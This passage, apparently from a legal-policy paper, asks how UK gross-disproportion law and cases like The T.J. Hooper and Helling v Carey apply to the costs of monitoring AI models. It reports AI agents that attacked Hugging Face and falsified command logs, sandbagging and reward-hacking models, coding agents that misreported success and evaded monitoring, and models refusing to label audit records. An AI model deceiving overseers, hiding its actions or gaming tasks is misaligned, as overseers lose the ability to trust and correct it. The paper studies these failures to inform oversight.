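A provider might also argue that its monitor prevents little harm because a blocked user can go elsewhere. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested the safeguards of several companies and found that some were robust while others could be defeated quickly and cheaply. It warned that terrorists could look for a company with weak safeguards. The provider may be right that blocked users will go elsewhere, but this looks like a weak legal defence, because only the risk from the duty-holder's own business counts towards compliance, and that risk falls when the user leaves. Accepting the defence would also let every provider use its competitors' poor safeguards as a reason not to improve its own.

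### Coverage of the harm

Coverage in the formula should be the share of harm that occurs in monitored traffic, which may differ greatly from the share of traffic monitored. A provider that monitors a fifth of its traffic may cover most of the harm if that fifth includes the agents with internet access. OpenAI monitored its largest training runs, but this did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

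Partial coverage can also prevent harm in traffic that nobody checks, if the possibility of a check deters misconduct. Economists Gans and Holden (2026) show in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that rare random audits can deter every type of AI agent, because the provider designs the agent's training and can set any penalty it likes. This works only if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which runs the provider will audit.

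The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, and some developed ways to falsify the record of their commands. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the breach, also found flaws that could have hidden agents' actions from internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the investigators have not verified the fixes. Until a provider has tested whether its logs survive tampering, it should count only the traffic it actually checks.

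### Measured detection rates

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags every run will catch all the bad ones. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) therefore sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs. The researchers then give some agents a secret side task and count how many of those agents the monitor catches.

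*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared four activation probes with two monitors that read text, using answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model. The best text monitor, Qwen3Guard, scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one 99.6% of the time, against 98.2% for the best probe. But Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computing as another probe that was only slightly less accurate. For most providers, the small gain in accuracy would justify running the text monitor only on cases a probe has flagged.

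The false-alarm rates were less reassuring. The researchers set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless answers. On new harmless answers, Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6%, but the probe with the best overall accuracy flagged 19%. A provider that relied on the original calibration for that probe would get nearly four times as many false alarms as planned. The researchers also did not test the monitors against attackers who adapt to them, so real detection rates could be lower.

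Probes have a clearer advantage when the text shows no sign of a problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports an exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which one team trained models to hide their abilities, known as sandbagging, and another team tried to identify them. Methods that relied on the models' text failed because the models imitated weaker ones very closely. Probes were more promising, but the second team still could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from weaker ones.

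A probe cannot simply be moved to a model it was not built for, but it can check another model's answers if its own model reads them. Guan and colleagues fed answers from a smaller model through Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and applied the probe they had built for the larger one. Later, harmless training had undone much of the smaller model's safety training, and attacks on it succeeded 50% of the time. Blocking the answers the probe flagged cut the success rate to 4.2%. However, the larger model has to read every answer, which removes most of the cost advantage of using a probe.

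For agents, the best evidence comes from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a set of nearly 11,000 records of AI models working on software and research tasks. It includes agents that cheated on their tasks, known as reward hacking, and agents that sandbagged. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test in October 2026 and added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, puts the reward hacking figure at about 98%.

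These rates are probably higher than a provider would see in practice. Researchers created most of the sandbagging examples by telling a model to sabotage its work and then editing the instruction out of the record, and METR warns that such examples are often obvious. Two of Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, also refused to label the records. Hall and Thompson thought a different prompt would have solved this, but a provider should check that its reviewing model will label the records it is given.

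### Models that reveal less of their reasoning

In METR's tests, access to an agent's written reasoning made sandbagging much easier to detect but barely helped with detecting reward hacking. An agent that cheats usually leaves evidence in its code, while one that deliberately underperforms may produce work that looks like an honest failure. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of sandbagging with the reasoning and 50% without it. If it can't read the next model's reasoning, it loses more than a third of its benefit but costs nearly as much as before.

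GPT-6 Astra has raised concern because neither a person nor a text monitor can read some of its reasoning. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, part of the model passes its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company was committed to keeping reasoning monitorable, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. Several critics were more worried that competitors would take the technique further.

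Developers have a reason to choose unreadable designs, because these can match an ordinary model's performance with 50% to 90% less computing. If a model needs half as much computing and its monitor needs the same amount as before, monitoring doubles as a share of the model's computing, even though the monitor is no more expensive. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that developers should not make models more capable by making them harder to scrutinize. Under the British test, a provider that chose an unreadable design could find it hard to argue that monitoring its model had become pointless, because a readable design might have been a reasonably practicable precaution.

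Readable reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed more than 140,000 records for signs that Claude had attacked real systems. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes how an AI monitor flagged about 1% of the relevant actions when it could read Claude's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. Claude had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this reasoning. METR had a similar problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the Hugging Face breach, because the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. A provider should therefore measure detection with and without the reasoning, and may need to run the monitor both ways.

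### Monitors that miss the same cases

The benefit of a second monitor depends on how many of the harmful cases missed by the first one it catches. If two monitors each detect 90% of harmful cases and their mistakes are unrelated, the second catches 90% of the remaining 10%, and together they detect 99%. If they miss exactly the same cases, the second adds nothing. Each monitor's own detection rate is 90% in both situations, so a provider can't use those rates to work out which situation it is in.

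If expected harm is £10 million and two monitors each catch 90% of harmful outputs, the first prevents £9 million, assuming it checks every output and the provider always acts in time. Under the same conditions, the second prevents another £900,000 if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, and nothing if they are identical. A provider that valued each monitor separately would count £18 million of benefit, which is more than the total expected harm. It should instead run the second monitor on known harmful cases that the first one missed, and count only those it catches.

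Two language models that read the same text are likely to miss the same problems, especially if the same company trained them on similar data. A convincing excuse in an agent's reasoning could fool both. A probe and a text monitor are a more promising pair because they use different evidence. Anthropic's tests support this, since its probe and classifier together did better than the classifier alone.

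### Acting on a detection in time

How quickly a provider must act depends on how quickly the harm occurs. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone found a way round all of a model's safeguards. The risk took three months to rise above the developer's limit, because novices needed time to carry out their plans, so a developer that responded within a month could keep the risk down. They chose the one-month figure arbitrarily and accept that it would be far too slow for harms that take only days.

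A monitor can act in time on nearly everything it detects if it stops an answer before the user sees it, but one that scores the text as the model writes it may flag harm too late. In Guan and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard typically raised its first alarm 3% of the way through a harmful answer, and the fastest probe 14% of the way through. The researchers did not establish whether the harmful part came before or after these alarms. The provider can hold the answer back until the check is complete, but this delays the answer for every user.

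For agents, the last factor, the share acted on in time, depends on the shutdown as well as the alarm. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitor raised the alarm but the automatic shutdown failed, so that share may have been zero despite a 100% detection rate.

### False alarms when harm is rare

False alarms are the main burden of monitoring that remains when computing is cheap. If a provider handles one billion exchanges a day and one in ten million is harmful, there are 100 harmful exchanges a day. A monitor with a 90% detection rate catches 90 of them. If it also flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, about the rate at which Anthropic's classifiers refused ordinary traffic, it raises about 500,000 false alarms a day, or more than 5,500 for every harmful exchange it catches.

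The proportion is very different where harm is common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real sessions by the research organisation Transluce, found that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. The second column below applies a 2% rate to 100,000 sessions, assuming an auditor that catches 98% of misbehaviour and flags 5% of innocent sessions.

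| | Weapons misuse | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cases checked | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful cases | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harmful cases caught | 90 | 1,960 |
| False alarms | 500,000 | 4,900 |
| False alarms per case caught | about 5,560 | 2.5 |

The auditor of coding agents has a false-alarm rate a hundred times higher, but its reviewers waste far less of their time. Hall and Thompson's study falls near this end of the range. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. A 98% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of the records contained misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

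### The cost of reviewing and refusing

If people reviewed all 500,000 daily false alarms in the weapons example at five minutes each, the provider would need about 5,200 reviewers working eight hours a day. At £20 an hour, they would cost about £300 million a year. A second automated stage that kept 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones would leave 5,000 false alarms a day, which about 52 reviewers could handle for about £3 million a year. It would also lower the overall detection rate from 90% to 85.5%.

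The 1% may be optimistic, because harmless cases that confuse one monitor often look enough like real harm to confuse another. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable monitor was better at telling cheating from honest failure in coding agents, where the two can look alike. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) found that an auditor rewarded for finding problems learned to invent them, and they had to include harmless models in its training to keep false alarms low. Their final auditor was a small model that matched a much larger one, so a low false-alarm rate does not necessarily require a large monitor.

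Five minutes may also be far too short for complicated cases. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors had difficulty finding the sabotage even with 90 minutes and AI assistance for each record. At 90 minutes a case, the 5,000 remaining false alarms would need more than 900 reviewers. A serious investigation also has computing costs. METR spent about $400,000 on AI models to examine the Hugging Face breach. Privacy law may also limit what reviewers can read.

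A provider can avoid the wages by blocking every flagged exchange automatically, but it then refuses 500,000 legitimate requests a day. If each refusal costs 10 pence in lost business, that is about £18 million a year. A softer response, such as having the model rewrite the flagged answer safely, may lose less business. In tests by Guan and colleagues, rewriting stopped attacks as well as blocking did and led to slightly fewer refusals of harmless requests. For agents, the provider also has to count the customers it loses when a false alarm halts hours of useful work.

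### Whether costs to users count

HSE counts only the duty-holder's own costs, so wrongly refusing a chemistry student's question affects the calculation only if the provider loses business. The calculation can therefore understate the monitor's burden on society. A provider with no serious competitors could refuse millions of legitimate requests, lose almost no customers, and record almost no cost.

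The rule makes sense because a provider that could count its users' inconvenience could add a large, hard-to-check sum to the cost of any monitor it disliked. The student's lost time also falls outside Asquith LJ's test, which weighs the owner's sacrifice.

Some refusals cause the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent, and these should count even under HSE's rule. If a monitor stops a nurse from finding out how to treat a poisoning, it creates a risk to health. It is natural to subtract that risk from the benefit, because the benefit is the overall reduction in risk. A monitor that prevents ten injuries and causes two achieves a net reduction of eight. As with savings, where the risk is counted can change the result, because the disproportion factor applies only to benefits.

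### Catastrophic harm

Some researchers think that AI could kill everyone. If a provider treated the severity of that outcome as unlimited, any monitor that made it even slightly less likely would have an unlimited benefit, and no cost could be grossly disproportionate to that benefit. The provider also could not use the calculation to choose between monitors, since one that halved the risk would have the same benefit as one that reduced it by a billionth.

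Edwards is a reason not to treat severity as unlimited. Doing so would bring back the plaintiff's argument that cost is no excuse, which the Court of Appeal rejected even though a man had died. It would also be self-defeating, because a monitor's false alarms might delay a vaccine researcher and so slightly increase the chance of a different catastrophe. The provider would then have to weigh an unlimited benefit against an unlimited harm.

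Extinction is also a finite loss if the provider counts only living people. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion prevents eight expected deaths. That is a substantial benefit, but a monitor's cost could still be grossly disproportionate to it. Counting future generations would vastly increase the expected deaths prevented, but it is doubtful that section 3, which protects people whom a business exposes to risk, covers them.

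Even when the severity of a harm is finite, an assessor still has to estimate its probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the factors that could lead to extinction but gives no probability for it. Experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covered 272 specialists, described dangerous AI capabilities as a low-probability, high-impact risk, and one doubted that practical measures could bring the harm below 100 deaths. HSE's guide figure for accidents that kill fifty or more people avoids part of the difficulty by limiting their likelihood directly, but somebody still has to estimate that likelihood.

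The provider can instead work backwards from the cost. Suppose a monitor costs ten times as much per year as officials would pay to prevent one death, and the disproportion factor is 10. The provider must run it if it prevents at least one expected death a year. For an accident that would kill a million people, the monitor must reduce the yearly probability by at least one in a million. If the probability without the monitor is one in 10,000, the monitor needs to stop only one such accident in a hundred. If the probability is one in a billion, preventing this accident alone would not justify even a perfect monitor. The provider can ask experts whether the monitor would achieve the required reduction, and record their answers and its reasons for preferring one to another.

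## How courts and safety regulators have priced precautions

To work backwards from a monitor's cost, we also need the price of preventing a death and the disproportion factor. Regulators have published figures for both. Courts rarely state either, but their decisions show which facts can make a precaution too expensive to require, or cheap enough that it must be taken.

### Marshall v Gotham

*Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1954), like Edwards, concerned a hidden fault in a mine, but the House of Lords ruled for the owner. Part of the roof of a gypsum mine fell and killed a worker. According to the headnote, the cause was slickenside, a smooth, slippery surface inside the rock. Regulations from 1938 required the owner to make the roof secure so far as was reasonably practicable. The company tested the roof by tapping it but did not put up props.

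In *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1952), the Court of Appeal considered whether props had been necessary in a mine. Lord Justice Jenkins held that a mine owner need do only what appears necessary and sufficient on the best assessment available just before the accident. He rejected the argument that an owner must install any support that is physically possible and affordable. Under that rule, an owner would have to prop a roof even if the owner's engineers had rightly advised that it was secure. If a freak fall then broke the props, the owner would be liable for not having used stronger ones.

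The House of Lords also found for the company. Lord Reid said that an owner must take a practicable precaution unless it would be unreasonable in all the circumstances, and that courts should be slow to call it unreasonable when lives are at stake. But slickenside was a very rare danger in this mine, and propping would have involved considerable, though not prohibitive, trouble and expense. Props would also have fallen well short of complete protection and might have given the miners a false sense of security.

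None of the judges needed a figure for the cost of the props or the chance of a fall. If props had become cheap, the company could no longer have argued that they were too expensive, but it could still have argued that they would not have held the roof. An AI provider could make a similar argument about a cheap monitor that misses most of the harm, particularly if staff would rely on it and take less care to isolate a dangerous model.

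### The T.J. Hooper

The precaution in The T.J. Hooper, a reliable radio, was cheap and would probably have worked. In March 1928 two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank. The US weather service broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day, but neither tug received them because the captains' own radios, one of them home-made, did not work properly.

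In *The T.J. Hooper*, four other tugs with similar tows left at about the same time as the Hooper and the Montrose and took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Three of their captains testified, and all three had heard radio forecasts. The trial judge, Coxe (1931), concluded that none of these tugs would have stopped without the forecasts, so he thought the negligence claim against the Hooper and the Montrose depended on whether they had a duty to carry working radios.

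Coxe found such a duty because radios were already common. One captain testified that 90% of coastwise tugs had them, and although many belonged to the captains, Coxe called their use "almost a universal practice". On appeal, in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) found on the same evidence that there was no general custom of equipping tugs with radios, since only one company supplied them and the rest relied on their crews to do so, if they had considered the matter at all. He still held the owner liable, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

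Some owners had radios and some did not, and Hand held that where practice is divided, a court can find that the careful owners were right and the others too slack. He did say that some precautions are so important that universal neglect would not excuse omitting them, but he did not need to go that far here. Lawyers often quote that line as if the court had overruled a universal practice.

AI monitoring looks like this kind of divided practice. Two companies are too few for a British inspector to treat what they do as established good practice, but an American court could treat OpenAI's monitoring of its strongest models as evidence that a competitor with no monitoring was careless.

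Neither judge put a price on the radio. Hand said only that an adequate set was available "at small cost" and was reasonably reliable if the owner maintained it. The evidence that a radio would have worked was much more detailed. The evening forecast predicted strong winds, but a gale arrived, with winds of up to 56 miles an hour. Even so, the Montrose's captain said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast. The Hooper's captain said "quite likely", though he later qualified this. A warning could therefore count as effective even if it understated the danger, provided a careful person would have acted on it.

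One barge was also overloaded, and before the voyage the other had been leaking more than a foot of water a day. The court divided the loss between the owners of the tugs and the barges. Carelessness with the barges reduced what the tug owner had to pay but did not excuse its failure to provide radios.

### Helling v Carey

In Helling v Carey, a court required a cheap eye-pressure test that eye doctors as a profession had considered and decided against. Barbara Helling first saw her eye doctors in 1959 and consulted them repeatedly over the next nine years. They blamed her problems on her contact lenses. They first tested her eye pressure in October 1968, when she was 32, and found glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. By then she had lost almost all her peripheral vision. One of the doctors thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

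In *Helling v. Carey* (Hunter, 1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye specialists negligent as a matter of law for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma. Specialists did not routinely test patients that young because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease, compared with 2% to 3% of older patients. A jury had found for the doctors, but the court reversed the verdict. It held that they should have given the test whatever their profession's standard, because it was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive and would certainly have detected the disease.

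The court did not calculate the cost of testing everyone. If a test cost $5, doctors would spend $125,000 to find one case among patients under 40, and more if they repeated the test every few years. Among older patients, where the rate is 2.5%, finding a case would cost $200. Hunter avoided this comparison by saying that the one young patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40. On that reasoning, the rarity of a harm hardly matters once the test for it is cheap. This is hard to reconcile with the Hand formula, which multiplies the loss by its probability, or with Marshall v Gotham.

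The first critic was a member of the court, Justice Utter, who agreed with the result but found it illogical to say that doctors who had taken all the precautions usual in their profession had failed to take reasonable care. He thought the court was really imposing strict liability, which makes a defendant pay even when not at fault. He was prepared to impose it openly where a simple and harmless test gives a definite answer and early treatment prevents irreversible damage.

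Medical critics questioned whether the test gave a definite answer. Many people with high eye pressure never develop glaucoma, and some people with glaucoma have normal pressure. Routinely testing young patients would therefore miss some cases and produce false alarms, each leading to further tests. The court counted the price of the test but not the cost of following it up. Someone who counts only the compute for a cheap AI monitor makes the same mistake by leaving out the cost of investigating the outputs it flags.

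In 1975 Washington's legislature passed a law requiring a patient to prove that a doctor had failed to use the skill, care and learning possessed by others in the profession. The law seemed to restore the professional standard, but in Gates v Jensen (1979), another glaucoma case, the state's Supreme Court held that the Helling rule had survived. The legislature had changed "practiced" in an earlier draft to "possessed", and the court reasoned that doctors may possess more skill than they usually practise. Courts in other states have mostly declined to follow Helling.

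### When low cost defeats a defence of custom

In The T.J. Hooper and Helling, the courts ruled against defendants who had done what many or all of their peers did. Each court believed the precaution was cheap and would have prevented the harm. In Marshall v Gotham, the precaution was not cheap and would not have prevented the harm. A claimant who shows that a monitor was cheap therefore still has to show that it would have prevented the harm.

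British courts give custom some weight too. In *Morris v West Hartlepool Steam Navigation* (House of Lords, 1956), a shipowner relied on a practice of leaving a hatchway unguarded at sea. Lord Cohen accepted that a clearly established practice "in like circumstances" weighs heavily in the defendant's favour. But this owner should have foreseen that men might be sent near the hatchway during the voyage, so the practice did not excuse it from considering guard-rails. AI companies would find it hard to rely on a practice of leaving internal tests unmonitored, because the practice is only a few years old and has already led to break-ins at other companies.

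A cheap and effective precaution may also be somebody else's responsibility. Slivak v Lurgi (2001) concerned a worker injured while building an air filtration tower, when a steel plate fell from its supports about 15 metres up. His lawyers argued that extra struts in the design would have removed the danger at little cost. Gleeson, Gummow and Hayne, three judges of Australia's High Court, found that the plate would not have fallen if the builder had followed the design. The designer's duty to make the design safe so far as was reasonably practicable did not extend to guarding against the builder's errors. A company that supplies a model with a working monitor might use this argument if a business customer switched the monitor off. The argument would be less convincing if the supplier could have prevented this.

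### Suits over warnings that nobody acted on

Several people have sued AI companies, alleging that a monitor worked but the company failed to respond. The best known case is Raine v OpenAI, which Adam Raine's parents filed in a California state court in August 2025. Their son had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The parents allege that the company let the conversations continue and alerted nobody. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safety measures. Both accounts come from the parties' pleadings, not from court findings.

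If the allegations are true, OpenAI's monitor was receiving the warnings, unlike the tugs in The T.J. Hooper, whose radios were broken. The company had already paid for detection, so the relevant cost is the cost of responding, for example by ending a conversation or having a person read it. The parents would still have to show that a response would probably have saved their son. Nobody can give the kind of evidence the tug captains could give about what they would have done with a forecast.

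Responding could be expensive. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was 1.2 million people a week. If someone spent five minutes on each, the company would need 2,500 reviewers working 40 hours a week, at a cost of about £104 million a year if they were paid £20 an hour. Automatic responses would be much cheaper.

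In another group of claims, people did review the warning. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools and staff identified an account discussing violence, and the company closed it. OpenAI did not tell the police, because it judged that there was no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims' families sued, alleging that OpenAI should have warned the authorities. The company's knowledge matters more in this dispute than the price of the monitor, since calling the police costs almost nothing. However, reporting every similar account would send the police many false alarms, and a court may have to consider how many of the company's warnings would have been useful.

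### The value of preventing a fatality

Regulators price harm starting from the value of preventing a fatality, the sum an official body uses for one statistical death avoided. This value is based on what people would pay to reduce a small risk, and is not meant to measure what a particular person's life is worth. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to reduce their own risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

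HSE's checklist for cost-benefit analysis uses £1,336,800 per death in 2003 prices, and twice that for a death from cancer. Its values for injuries range from £300 for minor cuts and bruises to £207,200 for permanent incapacity. These figures include lost output, medical costs and the human cost, and come partly from studies of road accidents.

A fatal injury at work costs society £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, according to the latest figure on HSE's web page *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026. The human cost is £1,694,000 and the financial cost is £570,000. Pipeline companies use a slightly higher sum. The UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association recommends a minimum of about £2.5 million in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), based on an older HSE figure adjusted for inflation.

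HSE also estimates that a death at work costs individuals £2,012,000, the government £140,900 and the employer £111,200. An employer that considered only its own losses would count about 5% of the harm. An AI provider's share of the cost when its model harms a stranger may be larger or smaller, depending on compensation and damage to its reputation, but under the legal test it must count the full value either way.

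At HSE's latest value for preventing a death, the £104 million review of ChatGPT conversations would need to save 46 lives a year for its benefits to match its cost. With a disproportion factor of 10, the British test would require the review if it saved five lives a year.

American officials use higher values. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million for analyses in 2024 prices, more than four and a half times HSE's value at $1.30 to the pound. But American agencies normally compare costs and benefits without a disproportion factor. For a high public risk with a factor of 10, the British limit would be about £22.6 million ($29 million) per death prevented, about twice the American one. With a factor of 2, it would be about $5.9 million, less than half the American one. A provider that applied a British factor of 10 to the American value would spend up to $137 million per death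 prevented, which neither country's officials recommend.

The value also depends on when the harm would occur. HSE discounts future costs by 3.5% a year but future safety benefits by 1.5%, because people put a higher value on safety as they get richer. A £1 million cost ten years from now counts as £709,000 today, and a £1 million safety benefit counts as £862,000. The difference is too small to matter for a monitor that a provider will replace within a year or two.

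### Where the disproportion factors come from

The most frequently cited disproportion factors come from HSE's submission to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. According to HSE's guidance, its nuclear inspectors took these factors as a starting point, and inspectors of other major hazards used similar rules of thumb. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* describes the approach used by those other inspectors. HID was HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate, which inspected chemical plants and similar sites.

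| Source | Type of risk | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|---|
| HSE at the Sizewell B inquiry | Workers | Up to 3 |
| HSE at the Sizewell B inquiry | Public, low risk | 2 |
| HSE at the Sizewell B inquiry | Public, high risk | 10 |
| HSE on hazardous installations | Close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly at least 2 |
| HSE on hazardous installations | On the edge of unacceptable | At least 10 |
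| UKOPA | Major pipelines | 10, unless the company has its own figure |

No court has endorsed these numbers. HSE gives more weight to accidents that could harm many people at once, and may also consider whether the likely victims include children, elderly people or hospital patients. A provider whose chatbot is popular with teenagers would therefore have trouble defending the lowest factor.

The factors also allow for uncertainty. HSE tells inspectors that a cost-to-benefit ratio of 2 may not differ significantly from a ratio of 1, given the errors in the estimates, so even a measure that costs twice its benefit may be compulsory for a low risk. It also expects companies to adopt new technology unless they can show "unequivocally" that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE wrote that instruction for industrial plants, but an inspector who applied it to AI would expect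 strong evidence from a provider that had turned down a new and cheaper monitor.

### A worked example from a chemical plant

HSE's checklist shows how to combine the values with a factor. In its example, a chemical plant has a one in 100,000 chance of exploding each year and will operate for 25 years. An explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. HSE multiplies the number of casualties of each kind by the value for that kind, by the yearly chance of an explosion, and by 25 years.

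| Harm | People | Value each | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| **Total** | | | **£9,283** |

A measure that removed the risk completely would therefore have a benefit of £9,283. Because the consequences would be severe, HSE multiplies this by 10, a factor it describes as unlikely to be exceeded. The company might have to spend up to about £93,000 over the life of the plant to eliminate the risk. It would have to justify using a smaller factor.

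The limit is only £93,000 for an explosion that would kill 20 people and cause about £37 million of harm, because the chance of an explosion over 25 years is one in 4,000. Using HSE's latest value for deaths, but leaving the injury values unchanged, would raise the limit to about £139,000. An error in the probability could matter much more. HSE warns that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true chance were ten times higher, at one in 10,000 a year, the original £93,000 limit would rise to about £930,000.

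A company therefore can't safely reject a measure as soon as its cost passes £93,000. HSE notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the factor is three, the cost would have to exceed roughly £280,000 to give the company a convincing case that the measure is unreasonable, unless it has already used the most pessimistic figures. A measure costing £200,000, about 21.5 times the benefit, is only just over twice the limit, so its cost alone would not be compelling evidence.

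### Automatic train protection

British officials rejected an expensive railway safety system after costing it and later required a cheaper one. After a collision at Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended automatic train protection (ATP) across the network. ATP continuously calculates a safe speed for the train and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds it. It would prevent many accidents in which a driver passes a red signal, but it would not have prevented the Clapham collision, which was caused by faulty signal wiring.

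British Rail tested Automatic Train Protection (ATP) on two routes. In 1994 it estimated that fitting the whole network would cost about £600 million and save about three lives a year. After discounting, this came to roughly £14 million per death avoided, about four times the £3 million to £4 million the railway then used as the value of preventing a death. The government accepted that the system was not worth installing everywhere.

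On the Sizewell B scale, a ratio of 4 would excuse the railway if the risk to passengers was low but not if it was high. But the railway's value of £3 million to £4 million was already several times the value road planners used at the time. It arguably included some disproportion, which applying a full factor on top would have counted twice. A provider that uses an unusually high value for deaths in a catastrophe should check for the same double counting.

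Engineers then developed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. It uses transmitters on the track at selected signals and other dangerous places, so it does not supervise the train continuously as ATP does. It is less effective at high speeds, but it could prevent most of the deaths that ATP would have prevented, and it was much easier to add to existing trains and track. Regulations made in August 1999 required the industry to fit it by the end of 2003.

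TPWS, the cheaper system, also weakened the case for ATP. If TPWS prevented two of the three deaths a year, ATP would prevent only one more. At the same price, the cost per extra death avoided would triple to £42 million. The same reasoning applies to adding a large reviewing model to a probe.

Two accidents showed the limits of this approach. In 1997, seven people died in a collision at Southall, west of London, after a train with its ATP equipment switched off passed a red signal. Two years later, 31 people died at Ladbroke Grove after a train without ATP passed a red signal. The 1994 calculation had assumed that some people would die in accidents that ATP could prevent, so those deaths did not prove it wrong. But the public was much less willing to accept that reasoning after the accident than officials had been before it. An AI provider that rejects a monitor because of its cost should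 expect a similar reaction if the harm occurs, even if its calculation was sound.

### Whether these values suit AI harms

A critic could object that regulators built these values for small, familiar risks. Road planners can count the deaths at a junction each year and estimate how many a new layout would prevent. People who are asked what they would pay for a slightly safer road have some idea of the danger. No comparable record exists for AI-assisted poisonings, and someone's willingness to pay £20 to reduce a tiny road risk doesn't show what society should pay to avoid an attack that kills a million people. HSE doubles the value for cancer, which suggests that one price doesn't fit every kind of death. Multiplying a precise-looking value by a guessed probability can also make the result look far more reliable than it is.

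A provider that refuses to state a value for harm still implies one when it chooses precautions. If it rejects a monitor that costs £30 million and would prevent one expected death, it has decided that preventing the death is not worth £30 million. A written calculation lets an inspector or a victim's lawyer see that decision and argue that the value, the disproportion factor or the probability should have been higher. HSE makes the more modest claim that cost-benefit analysis gives "a measure of transparency" to decisions, and it doesn't let a company rely on the analysis alone. Where serious harm is plausible and the science is too uncertain to rule a measure out, HSE applies the precautionary principle and does not accept the uncertainty as an excuse.

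This reply answers the objection to stating a price better than the objection to guessing a probability. The American value of preventing a death is less than five times the British one, and the usual disproportion factors run from 1 to 10. Estimates of the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a thousand. A provider and its critics could agree on £2,264,000 per death and a factor of 10, and still disagree about almost every expensive monitor. They might reach the same decision about a very cheap one, even using the lowest probability either side would accept.

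## Where regulators have required automated checks on all traffic

Once a monitor costs almost nothing per exchange, a provider needs a reason other than cost for not running it on everything. Regulators already expect banks and online platforms to run automated checks on very large numbers of payments and uploads. Data security law is less specific about what a company must check, but it includes cost as a factor. None of these rules uses the gross disproportion test or covers all traffic.

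### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

The US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to look for signs of money laundering and report them. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, enforces the Act. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank explains that a bank must monitor transactions on an ongoing basis and report suspicious ones of $5,000 or more, generally within 30 days of detecting them. The Act does not require software to check every payment. A bank can decide what to monitor based on risk, but it must give the work enough staff and money.

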